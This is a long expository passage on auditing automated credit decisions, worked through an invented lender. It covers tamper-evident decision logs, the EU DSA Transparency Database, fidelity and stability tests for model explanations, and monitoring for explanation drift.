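A matching hash proves that nobody has changed, removed or reordered the records since the lender lodged it, but not that the records are true or complete. Ben's false reason stays in the chain like any other entry, and if the program never writes a record for some refusals, the hash will still match. Brandes cites work on AI agents by Zhao and colleagues, which shows that a log written only by the audited party cannot establish that nothing is missing. The remedy is to compare the log with records that another organisation keeps. If the credit bureau billed the lender for 20,000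 reports and the chain holds 19,940 records, the lender has 60 applications to account for.

Decision records show which versions the lender used, but not who introduced them or why. The lender also needs an *audit trail*, which puts the decision records and every change to the system into one ordered, protected sequence. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) illustrates the need with an imaginary bank whose chatbot has recommended an unsuitable mortgage. Investigators must find out which version the customer used, how the bank had configured it and who had approved it. According to the paper, this information is scattered across development tools, configuration files and emails in many organisations.

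The trail would also help the invented lender limit the damage from the swapped labels. An entry might show that phrase table 8 replaced table 7 on 6 October, with the names of the programmer and the manager who approved it. The lender could then search for refusals that used table 8 to find everyone who may have received a false reason. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes similar records for American government agencies. Each agency would keep a dossier on the purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions of every AI system it uses, and the law would specify which changes to a model require a new public procedure.

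### How much an auditor can learn from a record

Research on *reviewability* concerns what an organisation must keep so that others can review its automated decisions. According to Brandes's summary, the framework that Cobbe, Lee and Singh published in 2021 covers what to record at each stage of a system's life, from commissioning it to investigating complaints. The framework does not specify a format for the records.

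Chernov (2026), in *Brain API*, tested one such format. The Brain API is a prototype that considers several ways of carrying out a request, eliminates those that break a policy and picks the best of the rest. It saves a "decision artifact" listing the candidates, the reason for each rejection and the final choice. Chernov compared this with the log of an admission controller, a program that accepts or rejects one proposed change to a cluster of computers. An auditor could answer all six questions from the artifact alone, but only two from the log: whether the controller admitted the request, and why it rejected a proposal. The log did not show which option served the request, what else was available, whether any alternative complied with the policy, or whether the decision could be derived again.

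This comparison favours the artifact because Chernov chose the questions, and some of them concern alternatives that an admission controller never receives. The prototype also scored six out of six although it didn't save everything that Chernov's definition of the artifact requires. It kept no snapshot of the circumstances, identified the request only by a label, and mentioned policy versions only in the text of its rejections, so an auditor might be unable to answer other questions from its records.

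Chernov's better evidence is that all ten decisions tested could be derived again from their artifacts, since this requires no judgment about what counts as an answer. But the test takes the recorded rankings and policy results as given and checks only that the program chose the highest-ranked candidate that had passed. For Ana, the equivalent would be confirming that 590 is below 600. Recalculating 590 from her inputs is a much harder test that requires the model.

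Brandes tested how many faults a machine can detect in a record by reading it, using three invented records and 164 copies with one defect each. An ordinary format check for required parts rejected all 51 copies that were missing a part and none of the other 113. It even accepted a record in which all 19 substantive fields were empty. Stricter checks caught every defect, but Brandes had designed them and the defects together, so this is weak evidence of how the checks would perform on real records.

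In one example, Brandes rewrote a record to present a split vote as unanimous. The record passed every check because only a log kept by somebody else could have exposed the change. In a second example, a program misapplied a rule, and the record accurately described what the program had done. That record also passed, but a person who applied the stated rule to the listed evidence would get a different result and see the mistake. The second example is a strong argument for keeping full records, because they let someone who was not there discover a wrong decision, even though they do not prevent it.

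### Billions of reasons in one public database

The EU has tried something like this under its Digital Services Act, a 2022 law. An online platform that removes or restricts a user's content must send the user a statement of reasons, and must send a version without personal data to the European Commission's DSA Transparency Database. Brandes reports that the database listed 4,703,188,975 statements on 16 November 2026. The Commission notes that its search page covers only the last six months, so this is about 26 million a day. The Commission's summary in early September showed 3.8 billion statements from 367 active platforms over 180 days, with 43% of the decisions marked as fully automated.

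The 43% figure is only as accurate as the platforms' own entries. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) notes that Facebook and Instagram described extensive fully automated moderation in their transparency reports but marked no fully automated actions in the database. Either one of these accounts was wrong or the platforms used two definitions of "fully automated". The European Commission has since aligned the database's categories with a standard template for platforms' reports, which makes such conflicts easier to find.

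Most entries explain little. According to *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026), Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023) analysed all 353 million entries that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the first 100 days, and found that platforms seldom used the optional fields meant for detail. Ranucci and colleagues also report an estimate by Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024) that more than 99.8% of entries cite the platform's own terms rather than a law, and cite another study in which nearly half of the platforms gave no meaningful information beyond the compulsory minimum.

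Ranucci and colleagues argue that the form is partly to blame. A platform must choose one of 17 categories, and the one platforms use most is "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions". Its subcategories include age-specific restrictions, although protection of minors is a separate category. A platform that removes a post under its rules on minors can truthfully choose either, and the form has no rule for choosing between them. The researchers also had a language model sort 447 policy documents into the categories, but a human annotator confirmed only about 30% of its choices in a small sample, so the overlap in the published form is better evidence. The lender could make the same mistake by adding "does not meet our criteria" to its phrase table, because that would be true of every refusal.

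Making a field compulsory doesn't ensure that it will contain an explanation. Brandes examined 25 recent statements from 25 platforms and found 18 in which no free text explained why the item fell under the rule, or 24 on a stricter reading. A language model did the coding and Brandes checked it, and nearly all of the statements came from one day. One platform had entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts. In another statement, the team explained that it did not know the date of the content and had copied the date of the decision so that the form would upload. A program that only looks for blank fields would accept both entries. A program could find stock phrases by comparing many records, and a lender can run this sort of check on its own notices.

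Outsiders can count these statements but can rarely test them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the database leaves out the moderated content and the options for redress. A researcher can therefore see that a platform removed a post as a scam, but not whether the post was one. The Commission publishes a hash with each daily file so users can confirm that a download arrived intact. Because the Commission supplies both the file and the hash, checking the hash would not reveal a later change to both unless somebody had kept the earlier hash.

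### How much to keep, and who may see it

The public database leaves out detail to protect privacy, whereas a lender that keeps everything puts privacy at risk. At 20,000 decisions a day, the lender would hold about 15 million records after 25 months, which is how long American lenders must keep applications. Each record would contain up to 200 facts about an applicant's finances, and many of the applicants would never have become customers. A thief who copied the records would get far more than the lender needed to explain one refusal. The GDPR's limit on retention applies to all the records.

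Early deletion can destroy evidence before a dispute is resolved. The European Commission's *Data Retention Policy* (2024) removes statements from the search page after 180 days and daily files from public download after 18 months, but the SCHUFA dispute took more than five years to reach judgment. Deletion protects a refused applicant, but she may also need the evidence, so the lender should keep her full record at least until her time to challenge the decision runs out, and longer if she has complained. The lender has less reason to keep all 200 inputs for approved applicants, although it needs some of their data to test whether it treats groups fairly.

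Deletion also interferes with the hash chain, because a checker cannot recalculate the hash of a record that no longer exists. The lender can avoid this by keeping the personal data in a separate file and putting only that file's hash in the chain. Before hashing each file, the lender should add a secret random value to it, because otherwise someone could guess the contents of a short record and confirm the guess by hashing it. After the lender deletes the file and the random value, the chain can still be checked, but nobody can explain the decision any more.

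Trade secrecy matters most when the lender shows a record to someone else. Ana's record reveals the whole three-input model. Dividing her income contribution of −40 by her income's distance from the average, −10, gives the weight of 4. The other two weights can be found the same way, and her score then gives the constant of 500. One record from a model with 200 interacting inputs would reveal much less, but a competitor with thousands of such records could train a good imitation. This risk is a reason to limit who sees the records, but not to stop keeping them. The CJEU's ruling on trade secrets already provides for such limits.

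Once the time for challenges has passed, the lender can delete the inputs and names and keep the version numbers, scores and outcomes. If it later finds a fault in an old phrase table, it can still count the refusals that used the table, but it can no longer write to the people who were refused.

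## How can a machine test whether explanations are any good?

A program can test an explanation without understanding it. If the lender has kept Ana's inputs, the model used to refuse her and the reasons in her notice, the program can change the inputs named in the notice and check whether the score changes. It can also generate the explanation again, compare it with the output of another method, and count how many decisions have an explanation that passes. Only the first test measures fidelity. The others are easier to run, but a false explanation can do well on all of them.

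### Changing the inputs that the notice names

The program replaces the named inputs with typical values, leaves the rest alone and runs the model again.

effect = score after the replacement − score before it

Ana's notice lists income first. Replacing her income with the average of $3,000 would raise her score from 590 to 630, an effect of +40. For comparison, the program also replaces inputs chosen at random. For Ana, a random choice changes the score by +40, +30 or −20, so the average size of the change, ignoring direction, is 30.

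fidelity ratio = size of the effect of the named inputs ÷ average size of the effect of equally many random inputs

Her ratio is 40 ÷ 30, or about 1.3. It can't be much higher in a model with three inputs that all matter. In a model with 200 inputs, most of which barely matter, a sound explanation should beat random picks many times over.

The direction of the change in score also matters. A reason for refusal must have lowered the score, so replacing its value with a typical one should raise the score. Checking for that rise shows that Ben's notice is false.

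| Case | Replacement | Score before | Score after | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, as notified: income | $2,000 becomes $3,000 | 590 | 630 | +40 |
| Ben, as notified: income | $3,500 becomes $3,000 | 550 | 530 | −20 |
| Ben, true main reason: missed payments | 5 becomes 1 | 550 | 630 | +80 |

The program must start from the notice, because Ben's stored contributions are correct and would pass. It also needs its own list matching phrases to inputs. If it uses the lender's faulty table, it will translate "income" back into missed payments, calculate that his score rises by 80, and pass the notice.

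The test takes one run for the notice and 100 for random picks per decision, or about 2 million runs for all 20,000 decisions. Computing the explanations took 128 million runs in the example with six groups of inputs. At a millisecond a run, one processor finishes the test in 34 minutes, so the lender can test every explanation it sends.

### Fidelity tests that contradict each other

*Comprehensiveness* is the drop in support for a decision when the named inputs are removed. A second test, *sufficiency*, keeps the named inputs and replaces everything else. If Ana's income is kept and her other inputs are set to average, she scores 600 and passes. If her time in the job is kept as well, she scores 570 and fails. The two reasons on her notice are therefore enough to explain the refusal, but her income alone is not.

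Neither test checks the sizes of the contributions. *Infidelity* does, by comparing the change that the explanation predicts with the change that occurs. In a version adapted to contributions like Ana's, the formula is:

infidelity = average of (predicted change − actual change)²

The true contributions of −40, −30 and +20 predict the effect of every replacement exactly, so their infidelity is 0. The false set of −10, −60 and +20 has the same total but is wrong by 30 points each for income and time in the job. Averaging the squared errors over the three single replacements gives it an infidelity of (900 + 900 + 0) ÷ 3 = 600. A more lenient test measures the correlation between predicted and actual changes, and the false set still scores 0.68 out of 1. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that checking only whether the contributions add up is useless for a method like SHAP,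 which passes by construction.

Any two of these three tests can produce the opposite rankings that Shanklin and colleagues warn of. Changing the settings of a single test can also reverse its ranking. In their credit example, an applicant gets 4 points for having both a short history and heavy credit use, 3 for delinquency and 2.5 for inquiries. If the program replaces both inputs named in a notice at once, the notice listing delinquency and inquiries scores higher, 5.5 to 4. If it replaces them one at a time and averages the results, the notice listing short history and heavy credit use scores higher, 4 to 2.75.

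Shanklin and colleagues conclude that such tests assume different meanings for an explanation, so the choice between them has to depend on the explanation's purpose. If a notice is meant to help applicants find errors in their data, the lender has a reason to replace inputs one at a time. An auditor who wants to know whether the listed reasons together account for the refusal would replace the corresponding inputs together. The lender should choose the test before it sees the results, or it can pick whichever one its notices pass.

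### Applicants who could not exist

Replacing inputs can produce an impossible applicant. Suppose the program gives a woman with no credit cards the typical card balance of $1,500. The model's training data included no one with a balance and no card, so its score for her may be meaningless. A large change in her score could then show only that the altered case is strange. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) lists this among the known problems of such tests, along with their sensitivity to the replacement value. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes earlier work in which the ranking of six explanation methods varied with that value.

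One remedy, known as ROAR, is to remove the inputs from the training data and retrain the model, so that it has been trained on data with the same gaps. According to *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026), this separates an input's importance from the effect of unfamiliar data, and a later method, ROAD, fills the gaps with estimated values instead. Retraining has a serious drawback for a lender, because it tests a different model from the one that refused Ana. If annual and monthly income are both inputs, a model retrained without one will use the other, and the test will make an input that the original model relied on look unimportant.

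A machine can test explanations by comparing real applicants, which avoids the need to invent cases. Blattner and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, worked with the research organisation FinRegLab to test tools from seven companies, and some open-source tools, on 3,000 credit card applicants. A model had rated each applicant's risk of default at more than 10%. When the better tools named inputs, other applicants with similar values for those inputs were also likely to be refused. An input could pass this test just because it was correlated with the real cause, so the researchers also changed the named inputs in the applicant's favour. Changing the named inputs reduced the predicted risk more than changing random inputs or closely correlated ones.

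All the tools that did well used SHAP and chose the inputs that raised an applicant's risk most. The others, which did well only on simple models, either ranked inputs by the size of their effect regardless of direction or used LIME, which fits a simple model to the black box's outputs for slightly altered versions of one case. Even the good tools reduced predicted risk only modestly, because a complex model with hundreds of inputs gives each one little weight. A small effect is therefore poor evidence against an explanation unless randomly chosen inputs have about the same effect.

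Testers usually have no correct explanation to compare with, so most measures indicate only roughly how one method performs relative to others, according to *XAI-Units* (2025). The lender can partly address this by running its explanation program on a model for which it knows the correct explanation. For example, it can test the program on Ana's three-input formula every night. If the program returns anything other than −40, −30 and +20, something is broken. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses another check, which scrambles the model's internal numbers. If an explanation stays the same afterwards, it cannot have depended much on what the model had learned. These checks can expose a broken program, but they cannot show that a particular notice is right.

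### Repeating the explanation and trying another method

For a method that samples, the program can run the explanation several times and compare the leading inputs.

repeatability = average, over all pairs of runs, of (inputs on both lists ÷ length of the list)

Suppose three runs each list four inputs. The first two lists match and the third shares three inputs with each of them, so repeatability is (1 + 0.75 + 0.75) ÷ 3, or 0.83. The program has to change the random seed between runs, because the stored seed would produce the same explanation every time, however crude the sampling. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compares runs that differ only in their seed and treats a later change as large only if it exceeds 95% of the differences between those runs.

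A related test makes small changes to an applicant's data and checks whether the explanation stays the same. On a German credit dataset, *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) gives LIME explanations stability scores between 0.64 and 0.79, depending on the model they explain. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) puts both SHAP and LIME below its threshold of 0.50 for a neural network on two financial datasets. Such scores don't show whether the explanation method or the model is unstable. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) found that changes of about 1% in the inputs moved their credit model's predicted chance of default by nearly 8 percentage points on average, so a faithful explanation of that model should change too. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) objects more generally that a model may treat numerically close inputs differently. The lender should therefore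 restrict this test to changes that leave the model's score for the applicant almost the same.

Comparing two methods has the attraction that the second might catch the first one's mistakes. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several methods and 21 had seen them disagree. The researchers turned the interviewees' complaints into formulas, including these two:

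feature agreement = inputs on both top lists ÷ length of the list

rank agreement = inputs in the same position on both lists ÷ length of the list

If SHAP ranks Ana's income first and her time in the job second, and LIME reverses them, feature agreement is 1 and rank agreement is 0. Pratama and Tseng found a similar split when they explained their credit model's output for 100 applications with SHAP and for 50 with LIME. In the overall rankings, the two methods shared eight of their top ten inputs but only one of their top three, and the input LIME ranked first was eleventh in SHAP's ranking. For a neural network trained on data from the COMPAS tool, Krishna and colleagues found that 10 of 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. In the same study, practitioners were shown conflicting explanations, and in 86% of responses they relied on arbitrary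 rules, such as choosing a favourite method, or admitted they had no way to decide.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. Ana's first reason depends on whether the lender compares her with all applicants or with those who only just passed, and both answers are faithful. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) observes that two explanations can pass the same fidelity test while naming different inputs. Agreement doesn't prove that an explanation is right either. Blattner and Spiess found that their weaker tools tended to fail in the same way, and any two methods would agree about Ben's contributions even though the phrase table turned them into a false notice. Reporting a conflict between methods is better than averaging them, as Pratama and Tseng's system did, because they found that the average reflected how they had rescaled the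 numbers, not a real consensus.

### A fraud detector over four later periods

In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) applied the replacement test to a model facing new data. Using a public set of card transactions with 376 inputs, Ozechi trained an isolation forest on the earliest 60%. This program repeatedly splits the data at random and flags transactions that take few splits to separate from all the others. Ozechi divided the other 40% into four consecutive windows of 59,054 transactions each. More than half of the inputs had a significantly different distribution in every window, but two tests found no concept drift, so the link between the inputs and fraud appeared to hold.

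For each transaction, Ozechi replaced the five inputs that the explanation ranked highest with their median values from the training period.

relative change = |score after − score before| ÷ |score before|

The explanations identified influential inputs much better than chance. Replacing the single highest-ranked input changed the score 23.8 times as much as replacing a random one, and with 20 inputs the ratio was still 12.2. The original model was left unchanged throughout, but its average score change from replacing five inputs fell from 0.0349 in the first window to 0.0317 in the last, a drop of 9.1%. The ranking of inputs stayed much the same, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.83 between neighbouring windows, so a monitor that compared only rankings would probably have missed the decline.

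The decline may not mean that the explanations got worse. The share of total importance they gave to the top five inputs also fell, from about 18% to 17%. If the model really was relying on more inputs, replacing the top five would have less effect even if the explanations were perfect. Ozechi's test cannot distinguish between these possibilities, and the study doesn't report whether a drop this small would have changed any fraud alert.

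Ozechi also retrained the model on newer data and tested whether the old model's explanations still described the new one's decisions. The old explanations had 0.72 to 0.77 of the effect of fresh ones, and the gap did not widen over time. They still beat random inputs by at least 13 to 1, so an outdated explanation would look convincing to anyone who compared it only with random inputs. The exact shortfall is uncertain because the paper describes the retrained models as using a single window of data in one place and all data up to that window in another. It is therefore sensible for the lender to produce new explanations with every new model. Ana's stored explanation doesn't become outdated, because it describes the model that refused her.

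Detection and fidelity fell together in the paper's data. Ozechi acknowledges this elsewhere in the paper but still concludes that measures of detection don't reveal a loss of fidelity. The original model's F1 score, which combines the share of frauds caught with the share of alerts that are correct, fell by 24%, far more than fidelity did, so monitoring detection would have given a stronger warning. The fidelity test has one advantage for lenders, who can run it on the day of the decision but may wait years to learn who repaid. The evidence comes from one dataset, one kind of model and one explanation method.

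### Counting the decisions with an acceptable explanation

Once a program can pass or fail each explanation, the lender can track a single figure.

coverage = decisions whose explanation passes ÷ decisions tested

If the explanations for 460 of 500 refusals pass, coverage is 92%, but it can be much lower for a small group. Those 460 might include 388 of 400 employed applicants (97%) but only 72 of 100 self-employed applicants (72%). The lender should report coverage by group, and should not lower the pass mark if coverage is lower than it hoped. Anyone who controls both the model and the tests can also deliberately make poor explanations look acceptable.

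Pathak (2026), in *TRACE*, proposes an Explainability Debt Score, the share of sampled decisions for which no available method gives a good enough explanation, so lower is better. Pathak calculates an explanation's quality from three components and sets the pass mark at 0.75.

quality = 0.5 × confidence + 0.3 × agreement + 0.2 × stability

*Confidence* measures how much of the variation in the prediction the top eight SHAP inputs cover. *Agreement* measures how closely the SHAP and LIME rankings match, and *stability* measures how consistent the explanations of similar decisions are from one week to the next. An explanation with a confidence of 0.95, an agreement of 0.43 and a stability of 0.90 scores 0.78 and passes. If its confidence falls to 0.85, it scores 0.73 and fails.

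None of the components tests fidelity, because none changes an input to see how the model responds. The lender's model has only three inputs, so the top eight always include all of them and confidence is always 1. If the two methods also agree and the explanations don't change, Ben's case gets a perfect score despite his false notice. Counting a decision as explained if any method passes also raises the pass rate. If two methods each pass in 80% of cases, independently of each other, at least one passes in 96% of cases, although the applicant receives only one explanation. A lender could keep Pathak's idea of a regular failure rate for each type of decision, but base it on the fidelity of the notices it sent.

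Pathak also fits a straight line to the weekly scores to predict when they will reach a limit of 0.25.

weeks remaining = (limit − current score) ÷ weekly increase

The paper reports on a year of operation at a fraud detection system that handled 50,000 transactions a day with a steady accuracy of 98.46%. Its score rose from 0.11 in week 1 to 0.17 in week 26 and 0.23 in week 52, when auditors arrived. Pathak says that the trend at week 26, a rise of 0.008 a week, predicted a breach in week 50, and that the breach came in week 52.

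These figures are inconsistent. From 0.17, an increase of 0.008 a week reaches the limit of 0.25 after ten weeks, in week 36. The reported scores actually rose by about 0.0024 a week over the year, and at that rate they would reach the limit near week 60. The score on audit day was 0.23, still below the limit, so by the paper's own definition there had been no breach to predict.

The other main finding has a similar problem. Pathak reports that transactions above $10,000 were 12% of the volume, had a failure rate of 0.62 and contributed 0.18 of the total score of 0.23. But 12% of the volume at that failure rate would contribute only about 0.07, and a contribution of 0.18 would require 150% of those transactions to fail. Pathak oversampled large transactions, which would have made up about 47% of the weekly sample, but if the score wasn't corrected for that, they would contribute 0.29, more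 than the entire score.

*TRACE* is a single preprint that nobody appears to have replicated, and Pathak has applied for a patent on parts of the framework. The paper also treats the AI Act's transparency duties as in force since 2 August 2026, although the EU postponed them. Its definition of a failure rate is useful, but its case study is not good evidence that explanations decay on a predictable schedule.

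### Models that people can read directly

Most of these tests exist because a second program has to explain the model. Rudin's alternative is to use a model that people can read, so that its own rules or weights are the explanation. The lender can calculate Ana's contributions directly from its three-input formula, without sampling or a second method that might give different results, and the explanation uses the same arithmetic as the decision. Someone still has to choose the reference applicants and translate the numbers into phrases. Ben got his false reason from this same formula, so the lender would still need to test its notices.

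The usual objection to readable models is that they are less accurate, and Pratama and Tseng's results show how much accuracy can be lost. They tested a combination of five complex models and logistic regression on 6,517 loans whose outcomes were known. Logistic regression is a standard readable method that adds up weighted inputs and turns the total into a probability.

| | Logistic regression | Combined model |
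|---|---|---|
| Chance of ranking a defaulter as riskier than a repayer | 0.866 | 0.954 |
| Good applicants refused, out of 5,095 | 570 | 40 |
| Defaulters approved, out of 1,422 | 473 | 364 |

Refusing another 530 people who would have repaid is a serious drawback, even if the explanations are clear. But logistic regression was the only readable model in the comparison. Rudin's findings suggest that a points table with separate bands for each input, or a short list of rules, might have refused fewer of these people. The lender can check by building the best readable model it can for its own applicants and counting how many more mistakes that model makes than the black box. If there are few, the lender has little reason to accept a black box and the tests it requires.

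A readable formula can also contain inputs that nobody outside the lender can interpret. Pratama and Tseng's data include a loan grade from A to G, an internal rating that already reflects the interest rate and the applicant's credit history. Their combined model relied heavily on the grade and ranked a previous default sixteenth of its 17 inputs. A notice based on that ranking would leave out the default, even though it had influenced the grade. The readable model was more informative here because it gave a previous default one of its largest weights. But a lender whose rule was "refuse anyone graded D or below" would also have a readable model, and could tell a refused applicant only that her grade was too low. To give her a useful reason, the lender would have to explain how it had calculated the grade. If another black box had produced the grade, the lender would need the fidelity tests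 again.

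## How can a change in the explanations be detected?

Explanations that pass every fidelity test in March may have changed by October. Applicants change, credit bureaus alter their data and programmers edit tables. The clearest sign of trouble would be a fall in the model's accuracy, but the lender learns only slowly whether a decision was right. A borrower with a three-year loan can default in its last month, and if the lender refuses Ana, nobody finds out whether she would have repaid. In *Monitoring feature attributions*, an account of practice at Google, Taly and Sato (2021) put the usual delay in lending, fraud detection and online advertising at days, weeks or months.

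Mougan Navarro (2025) distinguishes monitoring that can use outcomes from monitoring that must work before outcomes exist, in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*. Before outcomes arrive, the lender can compare only the inputs, scores and explanations with those of an earlier period. Comparing inputs gives all 200 inputs equal weight, though the model may hardly use most of them. Scores are easy to compare, but opposite changes can cancel out in a single number. Explanations contain one number for each input, scaled by how the model uses that input.

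### Training a program to tell old explanations from new

*Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2025) uses a second model, called the detector, to measure explanation shift, which is a change in the overall distribution of explanations. The lender would apply the method as follows.

1. It takes 20,000 past applications that it did not use to train the credit model, because a model can behave differently on cases it has learned from.
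2. It computes the contributions for each of them, which gives 20,000 lists of 200 numbers.
3. It does the same for 20,000 new applications, with the same model, explanation program and reference applicants.
4. It labels the old lists 0 and the new lists 1, mixes them, and trains the detector on half of them to predict the label.
5. It runs the detector on the other half and measures how well the detector separates old from new.

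The *AUC* measures how well the detector distinguishes new explanations from old ones. It is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen new explanation higher than a randomly chosen old one. Suppose three old explanations score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and three new ones score 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. The new explanation scores higher in six of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.67. A detector that does no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5, and one that separates the two periods completely has an AUC of 1. If the detector is a simple weighted formula, the lender can see from its largest weights which inputs' contributions have changed.

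Mougan and colleagues give an example in which a model adds two inputs. In the old data, input A ranges from 0 to 1 and averages 0.5, while input B ranges from 1 to 2 and averages 1.5. Each input's contribution is its value minus its old average, so both contributions average 0 in the old data. In the new data the inputs swap ranges, so input A contributes 1.5 − 0.5 = +1 on average and input B contributes 0.5 − 1.5 = −1. The predictions still run from 1 to 3 with the same distribution, so a monitor that compares only predictions cannot detect the change. The detector can reach an AUC of 1 because input A's contribution was at most 0.5 in the old data and is at least 0.5 in the new data.

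Similarly, if the average income of the lender's applicants rose by $500 and their average time in the job fell by 20 months, income would contribute +20 on average and time in the job −20. The average score would stay at 640, but more refused applicants would receive "Length of employment" as their first reason.

The contributions in an explanation add up to the difference between an applicant's score and the average score, so two applicants with different scores must have different explanations. Any change in the distribution of scores therefore also changes the distribution of explanations.

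An input that the model ignores contributes zero whatever its value, so a shift in it raises no alarm. Mougan and colleagues confirmed this by shifting an input unrelated to the outcome in 50,000 artificial cases. A test on the input detected the shift, but the predictions and explanations looked the same as before. If the lender records the make of each applicant's phone and the model doesn't use it, a popular new phone would set off an input monitor without affecting any decisions.

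Attributions do not change when an input the model ignores changes, which is dangerous if that input affects the right answer. Taly and Sato describe a task in which the right answer is yes when exactly one of two inputs is 1. In the training data the second input is always 0, so the model learns to repeat the first input and is always right. If the second input then becomes 1 for everybody, the model is wrong every time, but its attributions stay the same because the first input is as varied as before and the second still contributes nothing.

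Monitoring the contributions also misses pure concept drift, in which only the link between the inputs and repayment changes, because the program computes contributions without repayment data. Once outcomes are known, the lender can fit a second model to them and compare the two models' explanations for the same applicants. When Mougan and colleagues tried this on artificial data, the explanations differed even though the distributions of the inputs, outcomes and predictions each stayed the same.

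| Change | Inputs, one at a time | Predictions | Explanations | Is the model still right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs swap ranges | Alarm | Silent | Alarm | Yes |
| An irrelevant input drifts | Alarm | Silent | Silent | Yes |
| A relevant input that the model ignores drifts | Alarm | Silent | Silent | No |
| Only the link to the outcome changes | Silent | Silent | Silent | No |

In these textbook cases, the explanation monitor raises an alarm when the model is right and none when it is wrong. Real changes are rarely this simple, but an alarm about explanations is evidence that the model is treating its cases differently, not that it is making more mistakes.

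### How sensitive the detector is

The method's best results are for inputs that become correlated. Mougan and colleagues trained a model on the product of two independent inputs, then drew 50,000 new cases in which the two had a correlation of 0.2. Tests on each input alone detected no change, with p-values of 0.33 and 0.60. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if nothing has changed.) The same tests on the inputs' SHAP contributions gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷. The contributions change because SHAP divides a product equally between its two factors. The product averages 0 before the change and 0.2 after it, so each input's average contribution rises from 0 to 0.1.

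Researchers compared several monitors by increasing a change step by step and scoring how closely each monitor's reading followed it, with 1 for a perfect straight-line response. One experiment increased the correlation between two inputs. Another used US census data and increased the share of people from an ethnic group that was absent from the training data.

| What the monitor compares | Growing correlation | Growing new group, logistic regression | Growing new group, boosted trees |
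|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations, with a detector | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Predictions, by the distance between distributions | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Predictions, with a detector | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Ranking of inputs by importance | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Inputs together, with a detector | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Inputs one at a time | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Explanations scored well in every column, but so did predictions compared by distance, which came within 0.03 of them throughout and took almost no computation. The plain input test matched the detector on the new group, and Mougan and colleagues concede that the difference there is not statistically significant. The scores measure only how steadily a reading rises and don't include false alarms. Mougan and colleagues also state that the method cannot predict a loss of accuracy.

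A better reason to monitor explanations is that they help to locate a change. Mougan and colleagues trained a model on Californian data from 2014 to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied it to data from several places in 2018. The explanations differed least from the 2014 ones in California and most in Puerto Rico, where the largest difference was in the contribution of a person's place of birth. For another model, which predicted long commutes, the explanations differed most in Kansas. A lender with two models would need to monitor each separately, because the same change in applicants can matter to one and not to the other.

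The AUC also depends on which model and detector are used. On the same census task, it ranged from 0.52 to about 0.63 across the combinations the researchers tried. Very simple decision trees hardly reacted. An AUC of 0.55 therefore has no fixed meaning, and a threshold that suits one lender may be useless to another.

### What Google and Amazon monitored

Google has reported an incident in which attribution monitoring worked. In October 2019, Claudiu Gruia, an engineer responsible for models that recommended content to billions of users a day, received an alert that one input to a model had suddenly lost importance. The model's accuracy had fallen sharply at the same time. Another team produced the input, and Google later found that an infrastructure migration had left it missing for many cases. Gruia retrained the model soon after the alert. Two other inputs gained importance and made up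 for the missing data, and the model's quality recovered.

Taly and Sato tell this story to introduce a Google product, and they don't report how many alerts were false or how large the loss was. A count of missing values would probably have caught the fault too. The attribution added evidence that the missing input mattered to the predictions, which is useful when hundreds of inputs have small gaps.

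Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* that it is unclear when a change in attributions reliably signals worse performance, and that attribution methods can become unreliable on drifted data. Their alternative method pairs each new case with its most likely counterpart in the old data, restores some inputs to their old values, and estimates how much each input's change has added to the model's error. This is more useful to engineers investigating a problem than a changed attribution ranking, but estimating error without known outcomes works only under assumptions about what kind of change occurred.

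Google's product compares the average size of each input's attribution, ignoring direction. The result is in units of the prediction, so the lender could read it in score points. But if an input used to add 20 points for everybody and now subtracts 20, the average size of its attribution is still 20 and the product raises no alarm. The lender should therefore track the signed average too.

Google Cloud's *Monitor feature attribution skew and drift* defines skew as a difference from the training data and drift as a change over time in production. By default, the service checks once a day and sends an alert when an input's distance from its baseline exceeds 0.3. An operator can also add up related attributions, such as those for a loan's grade and purpose, and monitor the total. Google Cloud says the usual causes of a change include new data sources, altered logging, seasonal shifts in users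 and updates to another model that supplies an input.

Amazon's monitor compares rankings instead. *Feature attribution drift for models in production*, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describes a score called *NDCG* (normalised discounted cumulative gain), a measure of how well search results are ordered. The program ranks the inputs by their current importance, then divides each input's importance in the training data by a number that grows with the input's position in the ranking.

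DCG = sum over all positions of (training importance of the input now in position i ÷ log₂(i + 1))

NDCG = DCG ÷ the same sum for the original order

AWS illustrates this with an imaginary college that selects applicants by test score, school grades and class rank. The importances of these factors in the training data are 0.70, 0.50 and 0.05 respectively, but their order reverses in live use.

original order: 0.70 ÷ 1 + 0.50 ÷ 1.585 + 0.05 ÷ 2 = 1.04

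live order: 0.05 ÷ 1 + 0.50 ÷ 1.585 + 0.70 ÷ 2 = 0.72

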